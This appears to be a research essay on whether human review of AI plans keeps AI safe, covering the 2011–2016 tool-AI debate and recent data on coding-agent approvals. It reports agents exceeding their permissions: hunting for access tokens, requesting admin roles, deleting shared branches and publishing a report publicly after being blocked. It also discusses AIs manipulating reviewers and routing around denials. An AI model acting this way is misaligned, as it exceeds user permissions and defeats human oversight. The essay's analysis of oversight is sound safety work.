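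Planners often do better if they can act while they plan. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects many examples. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. A program that chooses which data to collect next learns faster than one that takes whatever people give it. Anyone who wants good plans therefore has a reason to let the planner act before there is a plan to review. The essay also repeats Bostrom's worry that an oracle could make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the part of the world they are about.

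Coding agents, which write software and run commands for their users, already act in this way on a small scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which an agent lacked the right credentials partway through a task. Without asking for permission, it began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. The agent was gathering resources that nobody had offered it in order to finish its work, though this is very far from taking over the planet's resources to answer a question.

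Restricting a planner to reading doesn't remove all the danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that reading a file can expose secrets and that instructions hidden in a document can redirect the agent. Developers can run the planner in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, but according to Anthropic, anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. So developers can meet this condition, but the plans will be somewhat worse.

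The report must also be safe to read. Bur's patient died because of a prediction, without having a plan to approve. A fixed reporting method would guard against this, but some reports are dangerous even when nobody has designed them to affect the reader. To judge a plan for a vaccine, a reviewer might need to learn how to make the virus spread more easily, and would still know this after rejecting the plan.

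Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model for a safe tool, can do harm. Gwern notes that so many drivers follow such directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Nobody approves this combined effect, because each driver approves only their own route.

### Time to review

On 25 May 2011 Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine several groups competing with planners of this kind. Tallinn expected enormous pressure on each group to improve its predictions, sabotage its rivals and cut the time its planner spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed, but did not think this very relevant, because he expected the first group to switch on such a planner to gain a decisive advantage. He later wrote that in that group's place he would feel confident of at least a week's lead.

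That answer fails if several groups stay close together. Even a week is a short time to judge a plan to build a new technology; one of Yudkowsky's defenders thought reviewers might need months or years.

Karnofsky also believed that nearly all software already worked by making suggestions to people. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gave counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without first suggesting it to the driver. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of using bracelets with blinking lights to tell a worker how to move. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook such software because it doesn't interact with them, and that human advice usually costs too much or adds too little.

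Most of Gwern's examples involve small decisions that a program makes millions of times, after engineers have tested it thoroughly. They are good evidence that people drop review when it isn't worth the trouble, but weaker evidence about rare decisions with enormous consequences. The trading programs are the exception. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern was not surprised, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking its trades.

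Gwern's economic argument explains why the pressure should grow as machines improve. If a machine takes time *m* to produce a plan and a person takes time *h* to review it, removing the person makes the whole process

1 + *h*/*m*

times as fast. With ten hours of planning and one hour of review, that is only 1.1 times. If a better machine needs six minutes for the same plan, it is 11 times. The reviewer is no slower than before, but now accounts for most of the delay. At some point, an organisation may prefer a system that makes slightly worse decisions without waiting.

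In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the humans gradually lost their part in choosing moves. At first grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked between moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable example for this argument, because programs can play millions of games and a bad move harms nobody. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the same change elsewhere, but thought the pressure towards it would always be there. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about current AI companies, which are building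 agents because their users want them.

An organisation could respond by hiring more reviewers. This would let people review more plans at once, though it wouldn't shorten the wait for any one plan. A company that tried to double its output with AI is a good test of whether organisations do hire more reviewers.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

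The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

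People did not single out the AI's work for less attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive human review, and received slightly more comments. The simplest explanation is that people reviewed a smaller share because there was so much more to review.

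The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so the thinner review caused no sudden drop in quality. But the researchers warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. A rate of mistakes that a software company can tolerate might also be far too high for plans with irreversible results.

This was one company, with an unusually generous budget for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations and gives a milder picture. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those that did was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The large drop was among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Human review of their pull requests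 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. People seem to keep up with review fairly well until one person directs more AI work than colleagues can read.

### How often people refuse

A reviewer with plenty of time must still be willing to say no. Users of coding agents face this choice many times a day, because by default the agents ask for approval before taking certain actions, such as running a command. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

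Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone does not mean that people are careless. To find out whether users notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

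Anthropic published these figures to promote a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automatic check, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers did badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not destroy their own files. Engineers protecting their own work may well do better. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

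Independent evidence is consistent with this, although it is self-reported. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said so. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it does not seem to arise only because heavier users hear of more problems and approve more actions.

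*Let the Agent Do It?*, another study from 2026, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect growing trust less than fatigue and pressure to deliver. That is a reason not to treat a long run of approvals as a record of checks the AI has passed, which matters for Karnofsky's idea that people could drop review steps once those steps had worked for some time. Many users have stopped checking altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off.

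One figure is more favourable to Karnofsky, who wanted people to review plans. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares forms of approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the usual request, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they would notice a dangerous one.

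Some plans are hard to refuse because they are so good. Armstrong expected many of the best plans to use the AI itself, and also argued this in *Tools want to become agents*. A reviewer who wants to stay in control has to refuse such a plan even if it would achieve the goal faster.

Companies already face a version of this choice. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic check the default for most individual users and small teams. It reported that the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, and that business customers who used it produced about 25% more pull requests. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with. But if both figures are roughly right, asking a person about every command was slower and less safe, and a company would need a strong reason to keep doing it.

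### Doing what the reviewer approved

In Karnofsky's procedure, people carry out an approved policy without using the AI. A coding agent usually carries out the plan it proposed, and it can depart from that plan.

Sometimes users don't know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a short script called "setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

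In other cases the instruction is clear enough to a person, but the agent does more than it was asked. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it tried to delete the shared copies as well as the user's own. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they requested. An agent can exceed a request in this way without breaking any rule about which files or commands it may use.

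Anthropic calls such behaviour "overeager" and says it documented the pattern in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company describes an agent that is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. A reviewer can judge the plan such a model proposes but can't count on the model to follow it.

Better obedience would solve only part of the problem, because a plan short enough to read leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out. Including those decisions would make the plan too long to review, and circumstances may change between the approval and the work. Someone therefore has to judge whether each unplanned step falls within what the reviewer meant to allow.

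Anthropic's automatic check has to make this judgement, and an early version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who said "clean up the PR" had not given permission to overwrite the project's history, and approving one action did not mean approving every similar one.

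A reviewer who rejects one step also needs to know that the AI won't reach the same result by a different one. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. That is useful if the alternative is safer. But when an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website.

### Stopping a plan

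Mistakes in review are tolerable if people can stop the plan in time. Experienced users of coding agents seem to rely on this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

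This can be a sensible use of attention, since someone watching an agent work may learn things that no plan would have included. But it works only if the harm becomes visible early and develops slowly. People at Knight Capital could see that something was wrong but couldn't find the fault before the losses mounted. Watching also takes effort, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

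Stopping a plan also doesn't undo what has already happened. An engineer can restore an earlier version of a program but can't make strangers forget a password that an agent has published. Tallinn's main fear, when he spoke to Karnofsky in 2011, was of "one-way transitions", changes that people can neither correct nor reverse. A plan that might cause one needs a much more reliable review, because there will be no later chance to catch a mistake. Reviewers could ask for plans that put irreversible steps last, but some goals, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild, consist almost entirely of such steps.

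### The user's intentions

Even when all the other conditions hold, the result could be terrible if the person giving approval wants it to be. Karnofsky accepted this, writing on 26 May 2011 that a greedy or unethical owner of his program would "get right down to taking control of the world". Better reports would only make it easier for that person to choose the most effective plan.

The remedy is to have someone other than the user approve the plans. Karnofsky hinted at this when he made safety depend on a user who would allow others to impose checks and balances. But under his arrangement, an unwilling user had no reason to accept them. Outside reviewers also need time and the power to refuse plans, so competition can weaken this safeguard too.

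### How the conditions combine

Suppose that each of five conditions holds with probability 95%. These figures are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If the five conditions are not independent, the chance that all of them hold is between 75% and 95%. It is lowest if no two ever fail on the same occasion, because the five 5% chances of failure then add up to 25%, and highest if they always fail together. For all ten conditions on the list, the chance is 60% if they are independent and between 50% and 95% if they are not.

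Tallinn called this reasoning the "too many ANDs" heuristic when he used it to question Karnofsky's hopes for a safe tool. Karnofsky had already used it against the Singularity Institute, when he said in a phone call that self-rewriting code was "just one more assumption" its supporters had to make. Both uses have the same weakness, because anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into more parts and giving each part the same probability as before.

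The conditions on the list also matter more for some plans than for others. If people can easily reverse a plan, the reviewer doesn't need to be very competent, and if a plan is harmless, it doesn't matter whether the review works. The 77% is therefore roughly the chance that review would protect people when the AI proposes something harmful, not the chance of a good outcome.

In practice the failures probably cluster, because a company in a race gives its reviewers less time, makes it harder for them to refuse a plan and may not wait to see how the last plan turned out. This clustering brings the combined probability closer to 95%, but it also makes one condition less likely to make up for the failure of another. For instance, people who reviewed a plan in a hurry would be less likely to watch the work closely.

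If review is the only safeguard and has a 77% chance of working, a harmful plan has a 23% chance of getting through. A second safeguard that independently stops 80% of the plans that review misses would reduce that to about 5%. With other safeguards in place, even quite unreliable review can be worth having, provided it catches things they miss.

Anthropic's study provides data on whether people and an automatic check miss the same dangerous commands. The automatic check missed 116 of 1,053. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. Asking people about every command as well would therefore have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Their attention is probably more useful there, if routine requests haven't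 already used it up.

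## What the critics conceded between 2012 and 2016

None of Karnofsky's main critics said that a person's approval was worthless. They disagreed with him, and to some extent with each other, about how much it was worth and under what conditions. A critic could accept any of four claims about plan review:

- Review adds some safety, so people are better off with it than without it.
- Review would work if somebody solved a particular problem, which the critic names.
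- Review is enough for certain limited tasks.
- Review is enough for any task that people might give a powerful AI.

Someone can accept more than one of these. The claim about a named problem needs the most care, because it may concede almost nothing. Everyone would agree that review works if AIs describe their plans perfectly and reviewers never make mistakes. How much the claim concedes depends on how hard the critic thinks the problem is, and whether solving it would be enough or would only remove one obstacle. Karnofsky's argument did not require review to be enough for every task. In 2012 he claimed that a tool would be far safer than an agent, which is much stronger than claiming "some safety" but still allows for disasters.

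### Yudkowsky's admissions in 2012

Yudkowsky conceded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that building a planning oracle "might be the right suggestion", but he did not think it so obviously right that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it. Hardly anyone else had found it obvious. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, had not proposed it, and the leading textbook's three and a half pages on the risks of AI did not mention it. One reader replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, both well known in the field, thought tool AI was the most likely approach.

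As Yudkowsky read him, Karnofsky also thought the institute's work would be wasted if a tool was the best design. Yudkowsky disagreed. He would have looked for mostly the same team to build a planning oracle, because it too needs a model of the world and a way to find its user inside that model. If the oracle never rewrote its own code, its builders could skip the problems of self-modification, but he thought this removed only one part of the work.

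So he could imagine specialists studying the matter and choosing a planning oracle. He listed what they would have to understand first, including "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He had thought about this question a good deal but had not "made too much progress on saying it precisely".

Yudkowsky wanted to know "what is being gained, and how much", so he assumed that approval gains something. But he was the most prominent critic of plan review and couldn't say how much, so he had no basis for saying that it was very little. Karnofsky, who proposed relying on approval, couldn't say how much either.

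In the comments, Yudkowsky went a little further and called a superhuman planner with thoughts that people could read "not unthinkable", though hard to develop. He was naming something that review needs, but he never said it would be enough. Readable thoughts would help a reviewer follow a plan, but they would not settle whether the search had picked the plan for its appeal to the reviewer, a worry he raised in the same post.

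### Armstrong and Muehlhauser

Armstrong wrote at the end of *Tools versus agents* that a tool AI seemed to him "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much". This is about the weakest form of the claim that review adds some safety.

Most of the protection Armstrong described comes from people carrying out the plan rather than reviewing it. He had found little difference between a tool and an agent until he considered who carries out the plan. In his example of the list of killings, people approve the plan and stop only after the second death. That protection would disappear if people approved plans for machines to carry out. His only support for review itself was a lukewarm remark about spot checks.

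Armstrong thought an oracle was a "more sensible" approach to look into for anyone who wasn't trying to build a fully Friendly AI. He didn't explain why in the post, and his readers disagreed about whether an oracle differs from a tool. One described a tool as essentially an oracle that people ask for plans. Another thought the oracle was more dangerous because it has the general goal of giving good answers, which could lead it to manipulate things outside the question, while a tool only reports which plans score highest. Armstrong mostly doubted that people could judge long plans from an AI's summary. He wasn't objecting to human judgement as such, since a person still decides what to do with the answer in either design.

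Muehlhauser's reply of July 2012 was mainly about how the institute was run. On tools, he relied on Yudkowsky's post and agreed that they were not much safer than agents because they could go wrong in hidden ways. He added that other developers have a reason to build agents because agents are powerful, and that even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had considered this problem and had suggested using a tool to improve the chances of building a safe agent later.

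The argument can be strong even if every team is fairly careful. If each of seven teams has a 90% chance of keeping to tools, and their choices are independent, the chance that all seven do so is only about 48%. Muehlhauser's example works even if the six careful teams never come to harm, so it shows a limit on how much review can protect the world but leaves open how well review protects the teams that use it. He also told Karnofsky that a self-improving agent was only one of the designs the institute was considering. Karnofsky still thought the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development.

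### Bostrom on untrusted oracles and previews

Yudkowsky said in 2012 that Bostrom viewed oracles much more favourably than he did. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* supports this. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle, and that people who would have to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. Asking for blueprints is a form of plan review. Bostrom also warned that ranking these systems by safety is less straightforward than it seems, partly because an oracle may leave everything to one person's judgement.

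He also conceded, as no other critic had, that even an oracle whose goals differ from its user's could be useful, because people could ask it for things that are hard to find but easy to check. His example was a mathematical proof. He was claiming that review is enough for certain limited tasks. The claim holds even if the AI is hostile, as long as people receive only the proof from it.

For larger plans, Bostrom considered previews. Would the user notice if something was wrong? His answer depends on where the description comes from.

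When he discussed tools, he expected that a user might not notice if a powerful search returned a solution that met the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. Someone who then follows the plan or builds the device can cause the same disaster as if the AI had acted by itself. He described an experiment in which researchers had a computer search for an electronic circuit that would oscillate without one of the components such circuits normally need. The researchers at first concluded that the circuit it found shouldn't work, then discovered that it was acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. They eventually noticed, but they were experts with a small, harmless circuit that they could test for as long as they liked.

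Bostrom was more hopeful later in the book, under the heading of ratification. He imagined people building an oracle to forecast what a planned sovereign would do. It shows them pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and the life stories of some randomly chosen individuals, and points out things they hadn't thought to ask about. If they see a ruined future, they scrap the design. Bostrom thought this had obvious advantages and some political drawbacks. But he had assumed for the sake of the example that the oracle already worked safely and gave its honest best guess, so he was describing what review could do after somebody had solved the problem of getting trustworthy reports.

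In her notes on the chapter, Grace doubted that a preview would help much if the AI was wrong about what its user values. The future is large and the preview is short, so the AI has to choose what to show. If it knew that some feature would horrify the user, it would presumably have dropped the plan, and if it had no idea that the feature mattered, it would leave it out of the preview. A preview therefore helps only when the AI suspects that something might bother the user but isn't sure.

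This is a good argument against previews where the AI picks the highlights. It applies only partly to random life stories, because the AI doesn't choose which lives to show. If 30% of future lives would strike the user as terrible, ten random stories would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The stories still have to be honest and include whatever makes those lives terrible, so sampling reduces Grace's problem but doesn't remove it.

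### Making the user's check part of the design

By 2016 Yudkowsky was thinking about AIs with more modest jobs. He set out some of these ideas on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia he had helped to found. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes such a system, a genie in Bostrom's terms, as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Painting one car pink is a task in this sense, but making as many cars pink as possible is not, because more effort always yields more pink cars.

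The page gives several reasons why a genie of this kind might be easier to make safe than a sovereign:

- It can ask its user questions before and during the work.
- Its designers can limit its power to what the task requires.
- Each task ends, and stays within some region of space and time.
- Explaining what counts as safely curing cancer may be easier than explaining everything that people value.

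An AI that can ask questions will do so only if it meets an ambiguous situation and recognises the ambiguity. If it confidently misunderstands its order, it will see nothing to ask about.

According to Arbital, moving from a sovereign to such a genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The move also creates a continuing temptation for the people who give the orders, which is similar to Karnofsky's worry about greedy users.

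The page lists the remaining problems, several of them familiar from 2012. One is how an AI can explain things to its programmers "without putting the programmers inside an argmax", meaning without searching for the explanation that scores highest on some measure of their reaction. Bur's patient died because of such a search. Other problems are how to make the AI's reasoning transparent and how to let people check its work as it goes.

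In March 2016, Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* combined these into one requirement with three parts. The AI has to use examples, instructions and answered questions to learn which outcomes would fulfil the task. It has to find an acceptable way of reaching one of them without bad side effects. After some further questions, the user has to be able to "verify that the resulting plan is actually okay".

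In 2012, Yudkowsky couldn't say what a person's approval of an AI's plan would add. He later came to consider a design incomplete unless the person could check the plan, but he did not claim to have solved the problem of making that possible. He called it a "superproblem" because it contains several others, including teaching the AI enough about the user's values to know roughly which results would be acceptable. Even a full solution would leave the separate tasks of building the AI and making sure that it accepts correction.

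So the page supports the claim that review would work only for bounded tasks, and only if somebody solved a named problem. But the name covers a lot. "The user can verify the plan" nearly restates what Karnofsky wanted, and most of what his critics had said since 2012 was about why that is hard.

### The argument about predicting the user's answers

A discussion with Christiano under the task page shows more clearly what Yudkowsky thought the check was for. Christiano was then working on his own designs that relied on human approval. Yudkowsky described an "online genie" that receives short-term goals, tries to avoid unnecessary effects, and reports its plans and their probable consequences for people to check. It then carries out the plans, and people look at the results before making further requests.

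This is nearly Karnofsky's arrangement with the execution step added back. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie of this sort. He also thought it possible that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case the genie would hardly be easier.

His reason was that the genie needs to know less about people. It could make a burrito without working out what they would think of the long-term effects of burrito-making AI on society. It would try to avoid unnecessary effects and would report any large ones it still expected. This would waste some effort on avoiding harmless effects and some of the user's time on needless checks, but the AI would not have to judge which effects count as harm. That partly answers his 2012 question about which effects an AI should mention, because the size of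 an effect may be easier to define than its importance to people. He expected that an AI given a careless definition would rearrange the whole universe to minimise its "impact".

Christiano objected that people would become a bottleneck. If each decision depends on advice from ten other AIs, and each of those needs human decisions on ten more, three layers already require a thousand human decisions. He proposed a copy of the genie that consults a person only occasionally. The rest of the time it predicts what the person would have answered and acts on the prediction. He made two claims about this "pseudo-genie":

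- It will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed too.
- If the person behaves sensibly, it will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the real genie would have failed too.

Neither claim implies that the real genie is safe, because Christiano assumed a genie that works well with human involvement and asked how much of that involvement people could remove. He expected most wrong predictions to do little harm, since even a crude model of people would not predict that they would order their own deaths.

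In a reply on 31 December, Yudkowsky (2015) said he thought the weaker claim was true "so long as nothing goes wrong". One thing that could go wrong is that the person loses track of what the system has been doing, because it predicted their last 99 answers instead of asking. He also expected that most genies people would want to build could not reliably predict their users at the moments that matter most.

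Yudkowsky illustrated his doubts about the stronger claim with ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction is reasonable given the earlier answers, but the person finds it absurd. A new situation may likewise appal people even though none of their earlier answers suggested it would. Yudkowsky called this gap between what the AI predicts and how people react "exactly the case for continuing to have humans in the loop".

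Small errors could also add up. Suppose a person would make a particular important remark in about one round out of 100. In any given round, the best guess is that they won't make it. Over 300 independent rounds, a real person would make it at least once about 95% of the time, while a system that always acts on its best guess would never predict it. A system that sampled its predicted answers according to their probability would avoid this simple version of the problem. Yudkowsky was thinking of subtler versions, such as a slow decline over a million simulated rounds in which no single prediction looks wrong.

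The exchange partly answers the question he had left open in 2012. Christiano suggested that a strictly superhuman AI would not need actual human involvement, because people would have no abilities to add. Yudkowsky answered that people are there to supply direction. An AI can be extremely good at answering well-defined questions and still be working on the wrong ones. On this view, review is most useful when it adds a judgement that nobody could have inferred from the user's past answers. This also explains how a person could usefully review a much more competent AI's plans, provided they can tell what those plans will lead to.

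But he kept the selection argument. He expected that if Christiano wrote down a complete approval-driven design, the search would find a proposal that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. Christiano would then add a correction, and the two would repeat the process. He guessed that they differed over how many small structural flaws a system can tolerate, and compared the problem to a space shuttle that explodes because one rubber seal is at the wrong temperature. Christiano accepted that they disagreed about the chance of disaster, but thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

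### How Karnofsky's views changed

Karnofsky had meanwhile moved towards his critics. By September 2016 he considered the risks of advanced AI an outstanding cause for philanthropy and thought the problem of giving an AI the right values was real. Karnofsky (2016) summarised how his thinking had changed in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on 6 September. He gave the details in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.

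His views changed mostly for reasons that had little to do with tools. In 2012 he took computer scientists' lack of support for the institute as a sign that they had strong arguments against it. His friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive, so he guessed that this was the experts' argument. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and had no particular rebuttal. He was then surprised by how well Bostrom's book was received, and a conference in early 2015 convinced him that no strong counterargument remained to be heard.

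Karnofsky also noticed that no AI researcher answered Bostrom by distinguishing tools from agents, and this made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all. This is weak evidence. He had concluded that no academic field could claim real expertise on these risks, and if he was right about that, the researchers' silence does little to show whether he or the institute was wrong.

His technical reasons are better. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A system trained by reinforcement already chooses actions, so building an effective agent this way might be much easier and faster than building an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had recognised both possibilities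 in 2012 but had felt they were unlikely.

These reasons concern two assumptions in his original proposal: that programmers can easily separate the calculation from the action, and that they can display the calculation in a form people understand. He did not say that the competence argument or the selection argument had persuaded him. He wrote that he saw a greater risk than before that the tool approach would prove infeasible, but that he did not think it had "no potential". He could still have believed that a tool, if someone built one, would be far safer than an agent.

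### The grade for each author

| Author and text | Claim the evidence supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* | Review adds some safety | He could not say how much |
| Armstrong, *Tools versus agents* | Review adds some safety | Most of it comes from people carrying out the plan |
| Muehlhauser, reply of July 2012 | Review adds some safety | Another team may build an agent |
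| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Review is enough for limited tasks | The answer must be easy to check |
| Bostrom on previews | Review would work if a named problem were solved | People need an honest forecast that shows what matters |
| Yudkowsky, Arbital pages of 2015–2016 | Review would work, for bounded tasks, if a named problem were solved | The problem includes most of the original difficulty |
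| Karnofsky, 2016 | Review adds some safety | Developers may be unable to build a useful tool |

The entry for Muehlhauser is the least certain, because he said only that tools were not much safer than agents, which could mean they were no safer at all. None of these authors accepted that review is enough for any task, and Karnofsky had not claimed that either.

Only Bostrom's point about easily checked answers describes something people could already have relied on in 2014, and it covers proofs and little that would change the world. Yudkowsky's online genie would do far more, but in June 2022 he denied that people could check any output of an AGI powerful enough for the purposes he cared about. The two positions can be reconciled, because in 2016 the user's check was one safeguard in an AI also designed to avoid large effects and accept correction. His 2022 denial was about whether the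 check could protect people from an AI without those other safeguards.

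## Designs from 2014 to 2016 that tried to make human approval work

Yudkowsky described what his online genie would do but not how to build it. Between 2014 and 2016, Christiano and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, worked on more specific designs. In these, human judgement guides or limits the AI's search, so that less depends on a reviewer catching the faults in one finished plan.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

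Christiano's first design dates from December 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains it with an imaginary human overseer called Hugh. The agent chooses what to do in two steps:

1. For each possible action, it estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

If *R*(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating of action *a*, the agent finds

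*a\** = the action *a* that maximises E[*R*(*a*)],

where E means the average over the ratings that the agent thinks Hugh might give.

The approval-directed agent differs from Karnofsky's loop in more than its score. Karnofsky's planner searches for the best outcome and only then asks a person for permission, so it may return a plan that nobody can understand. The approval-directed agent has no goal apart from Hugh's approval. If Hugh could not see that a plan was good even after long thought, he would rate it low and the agent would choose something else. This answers the competence argument, provided Hugh recognises what he doesn't understand.

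The agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and Hugh, which limits how well it can perform. In chess, it would play moves that Hugh considers good and miss a brilliant move that he mistook for a blunder.

The design also deals with two of the 2012 examples. Hugh would see what the reply to Bur's patient was likely to do and rate it very low. Armstrong's plan to rewire people until they agree would not get a higher rating because of the rewiring, since the rating is what Hugh would say if he were asked about the plan without it being carried out.

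Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because the agent predicts his answers. He can therefore oversee many agents at once, and they can predict how he would answer if he had more time, computers and assistants. He can also rate smaller decisions. If he rates how a chess program explores possible moves, rather than the move it picks, the program might play much better than he does.

All this depends on good predictions, which Yudkowsky told Christiano would have to be "really actually accurate". Christiano also worried that very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about, so he preferred to predict what someone would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

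Bad ratings from Hugh can also cause trouble. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking a detour. The agent drives across, even though a collapse might kill someone. Christiano suggested a heavy penalty for a collapse and a light one for needless caution. If Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.995, the expected rating for taking the detour rises to slightly above 0.995, so the agent takes it.

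Christiano expected most mistakes in such a design to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, the agent would behave half-heartedly and people would soon notice, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem. This argument is plausible for careless ratings, but less reassuring when Hugh makes a mistake that looks like success, because nobody has a reason to look for it.

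### Where a better overseer would come from

The agent gains little from being cleverer than Hugh, since it has to give up every good action he wouldn't appreciate. It may also find bad actions that he overrates. Both problems shrink if the overseer is more capable than the agent and can follow its reasoning. No such person exists for an agent beyond human ability, so Christiano had to explain where the overseer would come from.

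According to Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a weak overseer who thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then help oversee one that is slightly smarter still. The overseer, Hugh, consults a copy of the agent whenever he rates an action. He oversees that copy too, and may consult another copy while doing so. At first the copies are poor assistants. As Hugh rates more actions, the agent gets better at predicting him, so the copies become more useful and Hugh oversees better with their help.

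Mistakes could pass along the chain. Engels and colleagues calculated that a similar chain of language models would succeed only about half the time in the most favourable game. That estimate may be too pessimistic for Christiano's scheme, because the stronger system in each game was trying to beat its overseer, whereas Christiano hoped that each new agent would help. But he could rely on that help only if the previous step had worked.

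Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives a more detailed procedure, with two learning programs, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out immediately.
2. Otherwise, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not challenge it, the system carries it out.
3. If B does, a human operator examines the proposal with the help of further approval-directed agents. She scores A on the proposal and B on whether the challenge was appropriate.
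4. The system drops the proposal and asks A for another action.

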